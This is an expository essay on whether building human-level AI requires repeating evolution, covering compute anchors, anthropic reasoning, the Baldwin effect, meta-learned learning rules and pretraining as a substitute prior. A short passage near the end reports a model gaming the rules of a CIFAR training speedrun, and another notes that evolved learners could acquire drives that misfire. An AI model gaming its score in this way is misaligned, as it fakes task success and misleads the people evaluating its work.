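Machines would be much harder to power. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 10⁴¹ FLOP would take 7 × 10²⁸ joules, more than 17,000 years of the Earth's energy budget. Sustaining fivefold annual growth in compute for twenty years would therefore require chips thousands of times as efficient as today's, even if all the world's sunlight powered them.

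### What a better search could save

Natural selection did not aim at intelligence, and much of its work went into other things. Shulman and Bostrom list several sources of waste:

- Immune systems and parasites evolve against each other endlessly, which uses up selection that could have improved brains.
- Mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring.
- In a very dangerous environment, an animal may die before its ability to learn pays off.

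Cotra adds that the number of animals depended on how many the environment could feed, not on how many evolution's search needed. Luck also partly determined which animals reproduced, so engineers could use smaller populations and tests that measure ability more reliably. Artificial searches over learning systems already do both.

How much computation this would save is a guess. Shulman and Bostrom say it could cut the total by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵. Applied to Cotra's total, the first cut leaves 10³⁶ FLOP, about 13 years away at fivefold annual growth, and the second leaves 10³¹, about six years away. The third leaves 10¹⁶, which a single H100 could do in ten seconds. That is hard to believe, since researchers have run much larger evolutionary searches without getting anything close to a human mind.

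The starting figure could also be higher than Cotra's. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that animals have about 10²⁵ neurons in total, about a tenth of them in insects. Simulating all of them for a billion years with a simple model that uses 1,000 FLOP per second for each neuron would take 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP. Their full range of estimates, which covers models with different levels of detail, spans 13 orders of magnitude.

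Existing AI gives better evidence that evolution was wasteful. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. The animals in Cotra's calculation used that much in a hundredth of a second. If each FLOP had achieved as much in evolution as in AlphaStar's training, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, thought evolutionary search was so inefficient that he would cut the anchor's weight from 10% to 3%.

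This comparison applies to abilities such as recognising objects and playing games. It is weaker evidence about learning a new skill from little experience, the ability that Cotra thought might require an evolutionary search.

### One success does not show that a rerun would work

All of these estimates assume that a second run of evolution would produce something like a human mind. The success of the first run is poor evidence for this because of an observation selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom compare a scenario where intelligence evolves on most planets with life to one where it evolves on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both scenarios, everyone who asks how likely intelligence is to evolve lives on a planet where it did.

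The effect could multiply the cost. If a run that starts with the first neurons has a probability p of reaching human-level intelligence, engineers should expect to need about 1/p runs:

expected cost ≈ 10⁴¹ / p FLOP

If the chance is one in a thousand, the required computation rises to 10⁴⁴. If the chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, no conceivable computer would be enough.

What people can infer about p from their own existence depends on a disputed rule. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main candidates for this rule with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, ten people come into existence in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand do. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

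- The Self-Sampling Assumption tells you to reason as if you were a random member of the group of observers that exists. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only one person in a hundred is. The probability of heads is therefore 100/101.
- The Self-Indication Assumption first favours possibilities with more observers. Tails starts out a hundred times as likely as heads, which exactly cancels the effect of the room number, so heads and tails are equally likely.

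Under the second rule, our existence is strong evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be far more observers like us. The factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would outweigh almost any evidence from biology. Intelligence could still be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, so 1/p might be large. Many people also distrust the rule because it settles an empirical question with almost no data. It even makes it certain that the world contains infinitely many observers like us, provided there is any chance that it does.

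Under self-sampling, the mere fact that people evolved favours neither possibility, and other evidence has to decide.

### Octopuses, crows and the time left on Earth

Observers must find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, but nothing guarantees that they will find it in other lineages. Intelligent animals on distant branches of the family tree are therefore evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, can do more. A crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

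This makes it unlikely that evolution needed extraordinary luck to get from the first nervous systems to animals that learn and use tools. Luck could still have mattered at two points. The shared ancestor of these animals may have had a rare feature that made later intelligence possible, just as all animals with eyes rely on light-sensitive proteins from a common ancestor. The step from a crow's abilities to a person's may also be very hard, since it happened only once. But the first species to take that step might prevent others from taking it, as humans may have done by driving their closest relatives extinct.

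The timing of human evolution provides a second clue. Suppose intelligence requires n hard steps in order, each so unlikely that it would usually take longer than the Earth remains habitable. Among the rare planets that complete all of them within a habitable period T, the fraction that finish by time t is:

(t/T)ⁿ

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may remain habitable for another 1.1 billion, so t/T is about 0.8. If evolution required seven hard steps, 21% of successful planets would finish as early as ours did. The share would fall to about 1% with 20 steps and about one in five billion with 100. Evolution therefore probably did not require dozens of hard steps, although it could have required a few that were each almost impossibly hard.

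Engineers could skip any hard steps that came before neurons, such as the origin of life. Shulman and Bostrom also conclude that at most one hard step probably occurred since the human and chimpanzee lines split. Ahuja and Schmidt report an estimate by Erdil, who used a related model and found that luck could raise the evolution anchor by up to a factor of a million, to 10⁴⁷. In that model, the last hard step occurred about 300 million years ago, so no correction for luck is needed if the abilities that matter arose in the past ten million years.

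### Does the method bound anything useful?

Even a correct estimate for evolution might be little help in predicting how much computation people will need. Yudkowsky argued that progress in AI depends on new kinds of algorithm, so extrapolating from the methods of 2020 makes little sense. Nobody could have matched GPT-3 by running ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, with enormous computing power. On this view, 10⁴¹ FLOP may not be enough with the wrong method, and the figure is irrelevant if researchers find a much better one. Yudkowsky expected them to do so well before anyone could afford the computation in the larger anchors. Shulman replied that researchers usually discover the best algorithms for a given amount of computation soon after they get access to it, which would make computation a good guide to progress.

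In March 2026 Alexander looked back at the debate in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten. The review gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵, though Cotra's report has 10⁴¹. Alexander judges that Cotra was right about the most contested point, since AI did improve steadily as companies spent more on computation. The kind of shift Yudkowsky described had not occurred. But Cotra's central date, in the 2050s, no longer seemed plausible to Alexander, so Yudkowsky had been right to expect AI sooner.

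The main error was in the forecast of how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra relied mostly on a study of how much computation networks needed to match an image classifier from 2012, which was an easy target by 2020. That amount had halved about every 16 months, but Cotra assumed progress would be only about half as fast. She warned that she had spent less time on this part than on any other.

| Growth per year | Forecast | Later estimate |
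|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
| Computation, adjusted for better algorithms | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Over six years, the difference in the second row amounts to a factor of almost 700. With the later estimates, an updated version of Cotra's model puts human-level AI in 2030.

Alexander found that the choice of anchors mattered much less. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and a forecast that uses only a brain-sized network with tasks of hours to days gives nearly the same date. The forecast's record is therefore almost no evidence about whether rerunning evolution would take 10⁴¹ FLOP.

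## Finding a prior by searching over learning systems

An outer loop can be useful without repeating evolution. Engineers already have gradient descent, and they can search for only those parts of a learner that they cannot design well themselves. The search has four steps:

1. Propose a learner by choosing its starting weights, wiring, learning rule or rewards.
2. Let it learn for a simulated lifetime.
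3. Score the result.
4. Change the proposal in response to the score, and repeat.

The output of this loop is a prior, because each new learner has it before seeing any data. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* describes a formal link with Bayesian inference, in which training on many tasks gives a network a prior over tasks.

Searching this way takes a lot of computation because testing each proposal requires a whole training run. If one run takes an hour on one processor, testing 10,000 proposals takes 10,000 processor-hours. Many processors can test one generation in parallel, but the search needs that generation's scores before it can produce the next one. Most searches have therefore used small networks and short training runs.

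### How learning guides evolution

Animals don't genetically pass on what they learn, but the psychologist James Mark Baldwin argued in 1896 that learning can still influence evolution. Biologists now call this the Baldwin effect. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) used a small simulation to show how it works.

Their imaginary organism has 20 possible connections in its brain, and the brain is useful only if all 20 are right. One gene controls each connection and comes in three forms: 1 sets the connection correctly, 0 sets it wrongly, and ? leaves it to learning. The organism learns by setting all its ? connections at random on each trial until the whole brain is right.

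Without the ? form, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sets of genes, and an organism with 19 correct genes is no fitter than one with none. Evolution can therefore find the correct set only by chance. An organism that had it would probably mate with one that has about ten wrong genes, and their child would almost certainly inherit some of those.

With learning, the population has 1,000 organisms, each with up to 1,000 guesses. Half the genes start as ?, a quarter as 1 and a quarter as 0. An organism's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness:

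fitness = 1 + 19 × (1 − g/1,000)

Here g is the number of guesses the organism needed. An organism that never succeeds has a fitness of 1, and one born with all 20 connections right has a fitness of 20. The averages in between follow from the formula:

| Genes left to learning, with the rest correct | Possible settings | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 5 | 32 | 19.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.9 |
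| 13 | 8,192 | 2.1 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 1.3 |

A single 0 makes success impossible. The chance of having none is 0.75²⁰, so about three of the first 1,000 organisms have no 0s, and they typically leave 13 connections to learning. Such an organism has only an 11% chance of finding the answer. But its descendants do better with each additional correct gene, so selection can improve the genes step by step. The organisms pass on their original genes, including the ?s, but not the settings they learned.

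*Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) reports that the 0s disappear within about 20 generations, leaving roughly 55% 1s and 45% ?s. Twenty generations contain 20,000 organisms, about 2% of the number of possible gene sets. The search needs fewer organisms but not fewer guesses, since the first generation alone makes nearly a million guesses. Hinton and Nowlan argue that a guess uses far fewer resources than an organism's life, yet can be almost as useful to the search.

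The remaining ?s are a weakness in the result. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, argue that the original runs proved only that selection favours learning, not that learned behaviour becomes innate. They reran the simulation, continuing each run until all the organisms had the same genes. The fully correct set took over in 16.7% of runs, after an average of 2,026 generations. They estimate that its chance of taking over without learning is about 9 in 100 million.

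Learning that works too well can also weaken selection for built-in knowledge. An organism with five ?s is only 3% less fit than one with none, so there is little pressure to replace the last few. Fontanari and Santos found that the correct set was most likely to take over when organisms had about 256 (2⁸) guesses instead of 1,000. An engineer's search that gives learners a long time to learn may therefore find good learners but build little specific knowledge into them.

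The simulation also assumes that an organism can recognise the right answer when it finds it. Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge that this ability has to exist before the Baldwin effect can begin. In a real brain, the ability would have to come from something like Byrnes's steering subsystem.

Many artificial systems evolve some layers of a network and train others, but *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) warns that this division does not by itself demonstrate a Baldwin effect. That would require showing that learning changed what evolved.

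### Should machines inherit what they learn?

Computers can copy learned solutions straight into the next generation, which biologists call Lamarckian inheritance. Shuvaev and colleagues used a version of this in their compressed genomes. Lamarckian inheritance can make a search settle too early on a solution that small changes can't improve.

*A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect* (Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr, 2026) compared Darwinian, Baldwinian and Lamarckian evolution on puzzles about networks of points. In one puzzle, the program had to find as many points as possible with no links between them. "Learning" meant repairing a faulty answer by removing points. The Darwinian version made no repairs. The Baldwinian version scored the repaired answer but passed on the original, while the Lamarckian version scored the repaired answer and passed it on.

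| Inheritance | Points found, large random networks |
|---|---|
| Darwinian | 30.7 |
| Lamarckian | 37.8 |
| Baldwinian | 42.1 |

On a second puzzle, which asked for the best way to split a network in two, the Baldwinian and Lamarckian versions did almost equally well. Each version had 40,000 evaluations, but this count excludes repair, so the two versions that learned used more computation per evaluation. Although these puzzles are far simpler than training a neural network, they show that discarding what each learner found isn't always wasteful.

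### What the search can change

The best-known method of searching for initial weights is MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced in 2017. It looks for weights from which a few steps of gradient descent lead to good performance on many tasks. McCoy and Griffiths used MAML to distill their language prior into a network.

This differs from ordinary training because a prior that has a higher loss before learning can have a lower loss afterward. Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and the loss is w² on task A and 2(w − 3)² on task B. Training on both tasks at once gives w = 2, where the total loss is 6. Now suppose the network instead takes one gradient step, of size 0.25, on only one of the tasks. A step on task A halves w, and a step on task B moves w to 3 from any starting point. If the network starts at 2, it still has a loss of 1 on task A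 after the step. If it starts at 0, it has no loss on either task after learning that task. So 0 is the better starting point, even though the total loss there before learning is 18.

**Architecture.** In 2017 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le used one neural network to propose designs for others. They trained 12,800 designs on photographs and used each design's accuracy as the reward for the network that proposed it. *TRON* (2026) describes a search that starts from biological wiring. It gives random weights to connections found in the biological network and sets all others to zero. Mutations then change the weights and the wiring, while separate "species" keep the search from settling on one design too soon.

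How a search varies its proposals can matter as much as how it selects them. Erden and Faltings (2025) argue in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* that machine learning resembles an older view of evolution, which explained change by gradual selection and mostly ignored how organisms develop. They propose that machine learning borrow developmental principles that help explain how evolution can make rapid changes.

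**Reward functions.** In evolutionary reinforcement learning, each simulated animal inherits two small networks. One scores how good the animal's situation is and stays fixed for life. The other chooses actions, and learning adjusts it whenever the score rises or falls. Evolution can therefore select goals as well as behaviour, which is close to what Byrnes thinks the genome does, though on a tiny scale. The score also provides feedback throughout the animal's life, while the only feedback from natural selection is whether the animal survived and reproduced.

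**Learning rules.** A search can also change how experience alters the weights, which is the kind of search that has produced the strongest results.

### The rule DeepMind discovered

People designed almost all the learning rules in common use. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, a typical rule makes the program predict its future reward and correct that prediction after each move. In a *Nature* paper, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) let a computer discover both what to predict and how to learn from the prediction, and they call the resulting rule DiscoRL.

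The discovered rule is itself a neural network, the meta-network. The search works as follows:

1. A large population of agents plays games, each in its own environment. Each agent's network outputs its choice of actions and some extra predictions that have no fixed meaning.
2. The meta-network receives these outputs and the rewards. It defines the loss that each agent minimises, and so determines how the agent's weights change.
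3. The program estimates how well the agents perform after learning. It then calculates a meta-gradient, which shows how a small change to the meta-network would have improved their performance.
4. The program changes the meta-network accordingly, and the agents continue learning with the new rule.

The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first the agents' learning is aimless. By the end, some of the extra predictions carry information about events a moderate time ahead, such as large rewards and how uncertain the agent will be about its next actions, though nobody specified what these predictions should mean.

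| Rule | Games used for discovery | Tests in unseen environments |
|---|---|---|
| Disco57 | 57 Atari games | ProcGen, DMLab-30, Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |
| Disco103 | Atari, ProcGen and DMLab-30 | Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |

ProcGen is a set of games with computer-generated levels, and DMLab-30 is a set of tasks in three-dimensional worlds. Crafter is a survival game, NetHack is a dungeon game, and Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes. Across the benchmarks, DiscoRL beat the best existing methods or came close to them. The rule improved when the search used a larger and more varied set of environments. It also worked for agents that had many more parameters and were trained on much more data than those in the search.

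In these tests, agents had to learn each unseen game for themselves. The rule gave them a way of learning, but not the knowledge of keys and ladders that helped the players in Dubey and colleagues' study. All the test environments were games, which a computer can run quickly and score exactly. The results don't show whether the rule would work for a robot, which can't be run as quickly or scored as exactly.

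The search took a lot of computation because calculating a meta-gradient means working back through a series of weight changes. Oh and colleagues ran hundreds of agents in parallel and needed several special techniques to save memory. DeepMind's public summary does not include the total amount of computation. DeepMind has released the discovered rule, Disco103, so anyone can use it without repeating the search.

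Earlier work suggests that discovery can begin with much simpler games. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, found a learning rule using only toy environments, and agents trained with it still learned to play Atari games to some extent. A search can also have a narrower aim. OPEN, which *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) compares with Disco103, keeps a loss written by people and learns only how large each weight change should be. Nobody yet knows which kind of search is best, and Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, complained of a severe lack of comparisons.

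### Evolved networks that look untrained

In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025) evolved initial weights in a way that resembles Hinton and Nowlan's simulation. They briefly trained each network in a population by gradient descent, scored it, and chose the best as parents. The children inherited their parents' weights from before training, with random noise added. They call this evolutionary conditioning.

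In one task, a network had to balance a pole for up to 1,000 steps. Gradient descent alone and evolution alone both produced perfect scores. After 2,000 generations of conditioning, the network balanced the pole for only about five steps, no better than an untrained one. Yet its left or right choices matched those of the successful networks more often than chance.

The second task was to learn facts such as "a canary can fly". An unconditioned network needed an average of 1,597 passes through the data to learn them. After 4,000 generations of conditioning, a network needed 148, although it had shown no sign of having learned the facts before this final training. The one-weight example above shows that this is possible.

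The conditioning used far more training than it saved. With 100 networks per generation and 100 passes for each network, 4,000 generations take 40 million passes. Each later network needs 1,449 fewer passes, so about 27,600 networks must use the result before the savings match the passes used in the search. Evolution can make up for such a long search because every later animal benefits, but an engineer who needs one network can't unless the prior also helps with other tasks.

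The journal eLife published two reviews of the study in 2026. The first reviewer doubted that selection contributed much, and suspected that the method might amount to many short bursts of ordinary training in sequence. They asked for a control in which a network trains briefly, receives random noise and trains again, with no selection.

The objection needs qualifying, because children inherit the weights their parents had before training, so training cannot simply accumulate across generations. Selection could still favour weights that are already partly trained, and the added noise might itself affect learning. The weights in the second task began between −0.1 and 0.1, and each generation added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Over 4,000 generations, noise alone would spread them by about 0.01 × √4,000, or 0.63. Larger starting weights can change how fast a network learns, even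 without selection. A second control, with parents picked at random, would test for this effect of noise.

The first reviewer also suggested evolving networks on a range of tasks and then testing them on a particular one. Midler and Pan Vazquez used the same task for conditioning and testing, so their result doesn't show that the networks acquired a general ability to learn. The second reviewer thought the method was a rediscovery of ES-MAML, a 2020 version of MAML with an evolutionary outer loop. This reviewer also said that *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, a 1990 study by Keesing and Stork, seemed to show that the benefit depends strongly on how much data the learners receive.

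### Evolving a distribution instead of a network

A genome is too small to list a brain's connections, but it could make useful connections more likely. Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues explored this idea in *Double-Scoring* (July 2026), with newborn foals as their example.

Christopherson and colleagues' method works because a large random network usually contains a smaller one that already performs a task well. A program can therefore learn by choosing which connections to keep, without changing any weights. In their main experiment, they removed 81% of a random network's connections and got 83% accuracy on pictures of clothing.

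They then evolved the distribution of the random weights. Each genome was a small group of numbers that determined the average and spread of the weights based on the connected units' positions in their layers. The program drew a network from each genome's distribution, spent a few steps searching for a good subnetwork, and used the remaining error as the genome's score. The best genomes produced the next generation.

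In a small experiment on handwritten digits, Christopherson and colleagues compared a network drawn from the best evolved distribution with a random baseline. They describe the support for their idea as preliminary. The search also scored genomes by their error on the test data, so that error doesn't measure how well the selected genomes would do on new examples. A stronger experiment would evolve the distribution on some tasks and test it on others. If it worked, the genome would specify how to build networks in which solutions are easy to find. That is closer to what a foal must inherit than a finished set of weights is.

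### Who designs the worlds?

In 2019 the computer scientist Jeff Clune proposed combining these searches into what he called AI-generating algorithms. He argued that automating the whole process might be faster than inventing the parts of an intelligent machine and then fitting them together, as most researchers try to do. One search would find architectures, another learning algorithms and a third the environments in which the learners train. His main evidence came from the history of computer vision, where learned features had replaced hand-designed ones. He reasoned that learned learning algorithms might replace hand-designed ones too.

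The third search is the least developed. Clune and colleagues at Uber introduced a program the same year, called POET, that shows how it could work. POET generates obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers. It keeps a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and it regularly tries walkers on each other's courses. Some walkers eventually completed courses that direct training could not solve. But people had chosen the types of obstacles, such as gaps and stumps, so POET could never have generated a course that required language.

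Dupoux and colleagues proposed a more structured search in March 2026. Their learner has a System A that learns by observing and a System B that learns by acting. System M, the fixed controller in their two-loop scheme, switches between them and can replay memories. The outer loop searches jointly for M and the starting states of A and B.

The three parts depend on one another. A needs the data that B collects by acting, B needs A's understanding of what it perceives, and M needs reliable signals from both. Dupoux and colleagues therefore suggest an evolutionary curriculum. The search would begin in simple, predictable environments, which would gradually become more varied and less predictable so that all three parts could improve together. They have not built the system, and they think broad autonomous learning is probably decades away.

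Clune wants the search to generate its own environments, while Dupoux and colleagues would design theirs by hand. Either way, people have to decide what counts as a good environment or a good learner. Simple environments may reward simple tricks, but realistic ones take longer to simulate, which is a problem because the simulated lives have to run faster than real time.

The choice of score can also change which learner wins. Suppose one learner performs at 60% throughout its life, while another starts at zero, climbs steadily to 90% by the halfway point and stays there. The second finishes ahead and has the higher lifetime average, 67.5% to 60%, but a score based on short lives would discard it. Dupoux and colleagues suggest testing how many attempts a learner needs to master a new video game, or how many hours of speech it needs to learn a language. Such tests reward efficient learning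 more directly than a final score does.

Even a well-chosen score doesn't guarantee that learners will pursue it. Dupoux and colleagues point out that evolution selected animals for reproduction, but animals act on internal signals such as curiosity, and in a changed environment those signals can lead to addiction or self-harm. An evolved machine could likewise have drives that raised its score during the search but cause trouble in other environments.

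### AI models as the outer loop

Human researchers have so far done most of the outer loop's work in AI, but models now do some of it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that one OpenAI model carried out the later stages of another's training after a fairly vague request. It also reports that Anthropic says Claude can handle the incremental work between major shifts in method.

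A model that proposes learning systems has an advantage over random mutation because it was trained on text about what researchers have already tried. It can also run each experiment and use the results to revise its next proposal. But it needs a score to improve, and it may find ways to raise that score that nobody intended. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, three models tried to shorten the time it takes to train a network to 94% accuracy on a standard image dataset. Claude Fable 5 set a record and also gamed the rules.

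Speeding up a known procedure is also a much narrower task than designing a new kind of learner. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in early June 2026 that no AI system had yet designed its own successor without human help, but warned that this could happen sooner than most institutions expect.

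## Pretraining on human data as a replacement for evolution

Companies that build large language models train a network to copy what people have written and recorded, instead of repeating the evolution that produced human minds. A network that has to predict what follows "37 × 24 =" in many documents does best if it can multiply, although nobody built arithmetic into it. The people who wrote the documents had evolved brains and years of schooling, and the network learns from the results of both. Researchers disagree about whether it acquires anything like an evolved prior this way, or mostly facts and skills that people learned after birth.

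### The exchange between Sutton and Karpathy

In a September 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton argued that a language model learns to predict what a person would say next rather than what will happen next. He argued that it has no goal in the world, so it gets no feedback on whether an action was right. He also said that babies and animals do not learn by imitation, and Trask accepts that part of the argument in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*. According to TBPN Digest's *andrej karpathy weighs in on whether llms are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025), Sutton wants machines that act in the world, have motives such as curiosity, and keep learning after their release.

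Karpathy replied on October 1 in the post *Animals vs Ghosts*, which describes language models as ghosts, "a kind of statistical distillation of humanity's documents" (quoted by lnebres in *speaking with ghosts*). He agrees that animals hardly ever learn this way, but argues that nobody is going to rerun evolution and the internet already exists. He sums this up as "Pretraining is our crappy evolution" in the text that MarketNews reposted.

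Karpathy offers pretraining as one answer to the cold-start problem. Reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to build on, and a random network has almost none. If the right answer to a question is five tokens long and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, a network that picks at random needs about 50,000⁵, or 3 × 10²³, attempts to produce it once. A pretrained model that gives each correct token a probability of one half needs about 32, so pretraining has replaced 73 bits of blind search for this one short answer.

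Karpathy accepted part of Sutton's criticism. He agreed that a language model is not the simple, general learner that *The Bitter Lesson* recommends, because people choose the text, write examples for the later stages of training and design the rewards. AlphaZero did not persuade him, because Go is a closed game with fixed rules. But AlphaGo Zero surpassed AlphaGo without imitating people, which is one piece of evidence for Sutton. Where a program can easily try things and check the results, human examples may bring no lasting advantage.

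Trask objects that throwing away what people and nature have learned would take an enormous amount of computation, and that Sutton is in effect asking to rerun evolution. The objection holds only if the learner Sutton wants is hard to find. If Byrnes is right that people could write an equivalent of the genome's instructions by hand, the machine would still have to learn from its own experience, but nobody would have to rerun evolution. Sutton has since founded the company Oak Lab with Khurram Javed to build agents that learn from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

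### What in a machine corresponds to evolution?

Buckman compares training to evolution and learning from context to learning within a human lifetime, and points to a mathematical link between training and evolution. Under certain assumptions, natural selection changes a trait in the direction that raises fitness fastest, much as gradient descent changes weights in the direction that improves the score. Both absorb new information slowly and can destroy an old ability while adding a new one. If the comparison is right, a trained model should learn a task quickly from a few examples in its context. Learning the same task through weight changes should take much more data, since that amounts to further evolution.

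Byrnes compares evolution to a search over architectures and reward functions, so in his view training corresponds to childhood. If he is right, a language model lacks the brain's learning method, and training on more text will not supply it. But a better learning method should let a network with random weights learn a language from about as many words as a child hears.

Patel takes a similar position in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so no genome could hold them. Patel concludes that evolution found good settings and loss functions, and that people learn the equivalent of the weights during their lives.

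| Comparison | Counterpart of evolution | Counterpart of a lifetime | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buckman | Training the weights | Learning from context | New tasks take little data in context and much more through the weights |
| Byrnes | Search over designs and rewards | Training the weights | A better learning method could start from random weights and a child's data |
| Patel | Choice of settings and losses | Training the weights | Pretrained models still need far more data than people for each new skill |

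The argument from genome size is less decisive for small models. Karpathy told Patel that a "cognitive core", a model with most of its factual knowledge removed but its ability to think intact, might need about a billion parameters. At four bits each, they would take up 500 megabytes, which is less than the whole human genome but still four to eight times as much as the DNA under detectable selection. Nobody has built such a core, and the blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, doubts that it would work, because thinking seems to draw on a lot of knowledge.

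Patel also told Karpathy that evolution gives people an algorithm for finding knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. thezvi replies that evolution does supply a lot of knowledge, or the beginnings of it, in remarkably few bits. The mouse that runs from an expanding dark shape is an example. If people learn some things quickly because of inherited knowledge and others because of a good general method, no single ratio describes how much better they learn than machines.

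### The data that each added skill requires

If pretraining on trillions of words only makes up for a missing prior, a pretrained model should learn new skills from as little data as a person needs. Patel argues that it does not. For each skill, companies hire at least hundreds of experts to write example answers, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. Some companies advertise for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files. The model then practises each task hundreds or thousands of times. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, and an educated person needs far fewer than a hundred teachers to learn another programming language.

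This is good evidence that pretraining does not give a model a person's ability to learn a skill permanently from a little practice. It is weaker evidence about how little data a model would need. Companies buy enough data to make a product reliable for many users, and one trained model can serve billions of sessions, so they have little reason to stop at the minimum. A fairer test would give a model and a person the same small amount of material.

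Google researchers did this in 2024 with Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea that has fewer than 200 speakers and is almost absent from the internet. They put a 500-page grammar, a list of about 2,000 words and some 400 translated sentences into the context of Gemini 1.5, and a person studied the same materials. The model translated English into Kalamang about as well as the person, but was clearly worse at translating Kalamang into English. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all the benefit models got from the book came from its translated examples rather than its explanations of grammar.

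More recent models do well in other unfamiliar settings. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on most levels of ARC-AGI-3. These results fit Buckman's prediction and contradict the idea that pretrained models always need far more examples than people.

### How a network can learn without changing its weights

Karpathy suggested to Patel that a model may run a small version of gradient descent inside itself while it reads its context. A simple case shows how. Suppose the context contains examples, each with an input xⱼ and an answer yⱼ, and the task is to predict the answer for a new input x as w · x. Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent on the squared error, of size η, gives:

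w = η Σ yⱼ xⱼ

The prediction for the new input is then:

w · x = η Σ (xⱼ · x) yⱼ

This has the form of an attention layer, which takes a weighted sum of information from earlier items. Here the information is the answer yⱼ, and the weight is the similarity between xⱼ and x. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that small transformers trained on such problems learn to do nearly this calculation. Large language models probably do something more complicated, but in the simple case training acts as an outer loop that produces a learning method, which then runs without changing the network's weights.

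Context also has far more room for detail than the weights do. In the interview that thezvi reviews, Patel considers a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per parameter, its weights can store about 0.07 bits per training token. Its working memory uses about 320 kilobytes per token of context, roughly 34 million times as much. That may be why a model can use the exact wording of a document in its context but has only what Karpathy calls a hazy recollection of its training text. However, the working memory normally disappears at the end of the session, while a person keeps much of what they learn in a week of study.

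### Fine-tuning on a few examples

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a particular task. In 2023 Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a text-prediction model into a general assistant using only 1,000 example answers. Human judges rated its replies as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. In 2025 Yiping Wang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a small Qwen model using a single mathematical problem, which it attempted repeatedly. Its score on a standard test rose from 36% to 73.6%.

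A single problem cannot contain that much mathematics, so the model must have learned most of it already. Rulin Shao and colleagues found further evidence for this in a related Qwen model. Its score rose by 29 points when they rewarded correct answers and by 21 points when they gave rewards at random. Random rewards had little effect on models from some other families. Fine-tuning on a few examples can therefore bring out an ability that a model already has, which is much easier than learning a new one.

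Danny Hernandez and colleagues measured the value of pretraining for a newer subject in 2021. They trained some networks on English text and then on Python code, and others on Python alone. They then estimated how much additional Python the second group would have needed to predict code equally well:

additional Python ≈ 19,000 × F^0.18 × N^0.38

F is the number of characters of Python in the fine-tuning data, and N is the number of parameters. For a network with 100 million parameters and a million characters of Python, the formula gives about 250 million characters, 250 times the Python that the pretrained network used. With ten million characters, the multiple falls to 38, so pretraining helps most when examples are scarce, as one would expect of a prior.

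These savings are large, but still far below the gap between models and people: a leading model reads at least tens of thousands of times as much as a person. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the savings apply to learning a single added subject, while the gap covers everything a learner ever reads. Even so, they suggest that a missing prior explains part of the gap and that the method of changing the weights explains some of the rest.

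### Biases acquired in pretraining

Pretraining can also change which rule a network learns when the examples fit several. In 2022 Aaron Mueller and colleagues tested this with English questions like those in the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. They trained networks on sentences that fit both the first-verb rule and the main-clause rule. Networks pretrained on ordinary text generalised according to the main-clause rule, while networks that started from random weights did not, even though both saw the same question examples.

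Mueller and Tal Linzen found in 2023 that pretraining on simple language, such as speech to children, can produce this preference with about a tenth as much data as more typical text requires. The language children hear may therefore teach a grammatical bias better than its small size suggests.

A network can learn to recognise grammatical features well before it develops a bias towards using them. Alex Warstadt and colleagues (2020) pretrained networks on between one million and a billion words and compared them with one trained on about 30 billion. The networks could recognise grammatical features after fairly little training. But when a grammatical feature and a superficial one, such as the order of two words, explained the examples equally well, they tended to rely on the superficial one. Only the network trained on 30 billion words regularly favoured the grammatical feature. Children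 make the same choice after hearing far fewer words, so pretraining can produce a similar bias, but with much more data.

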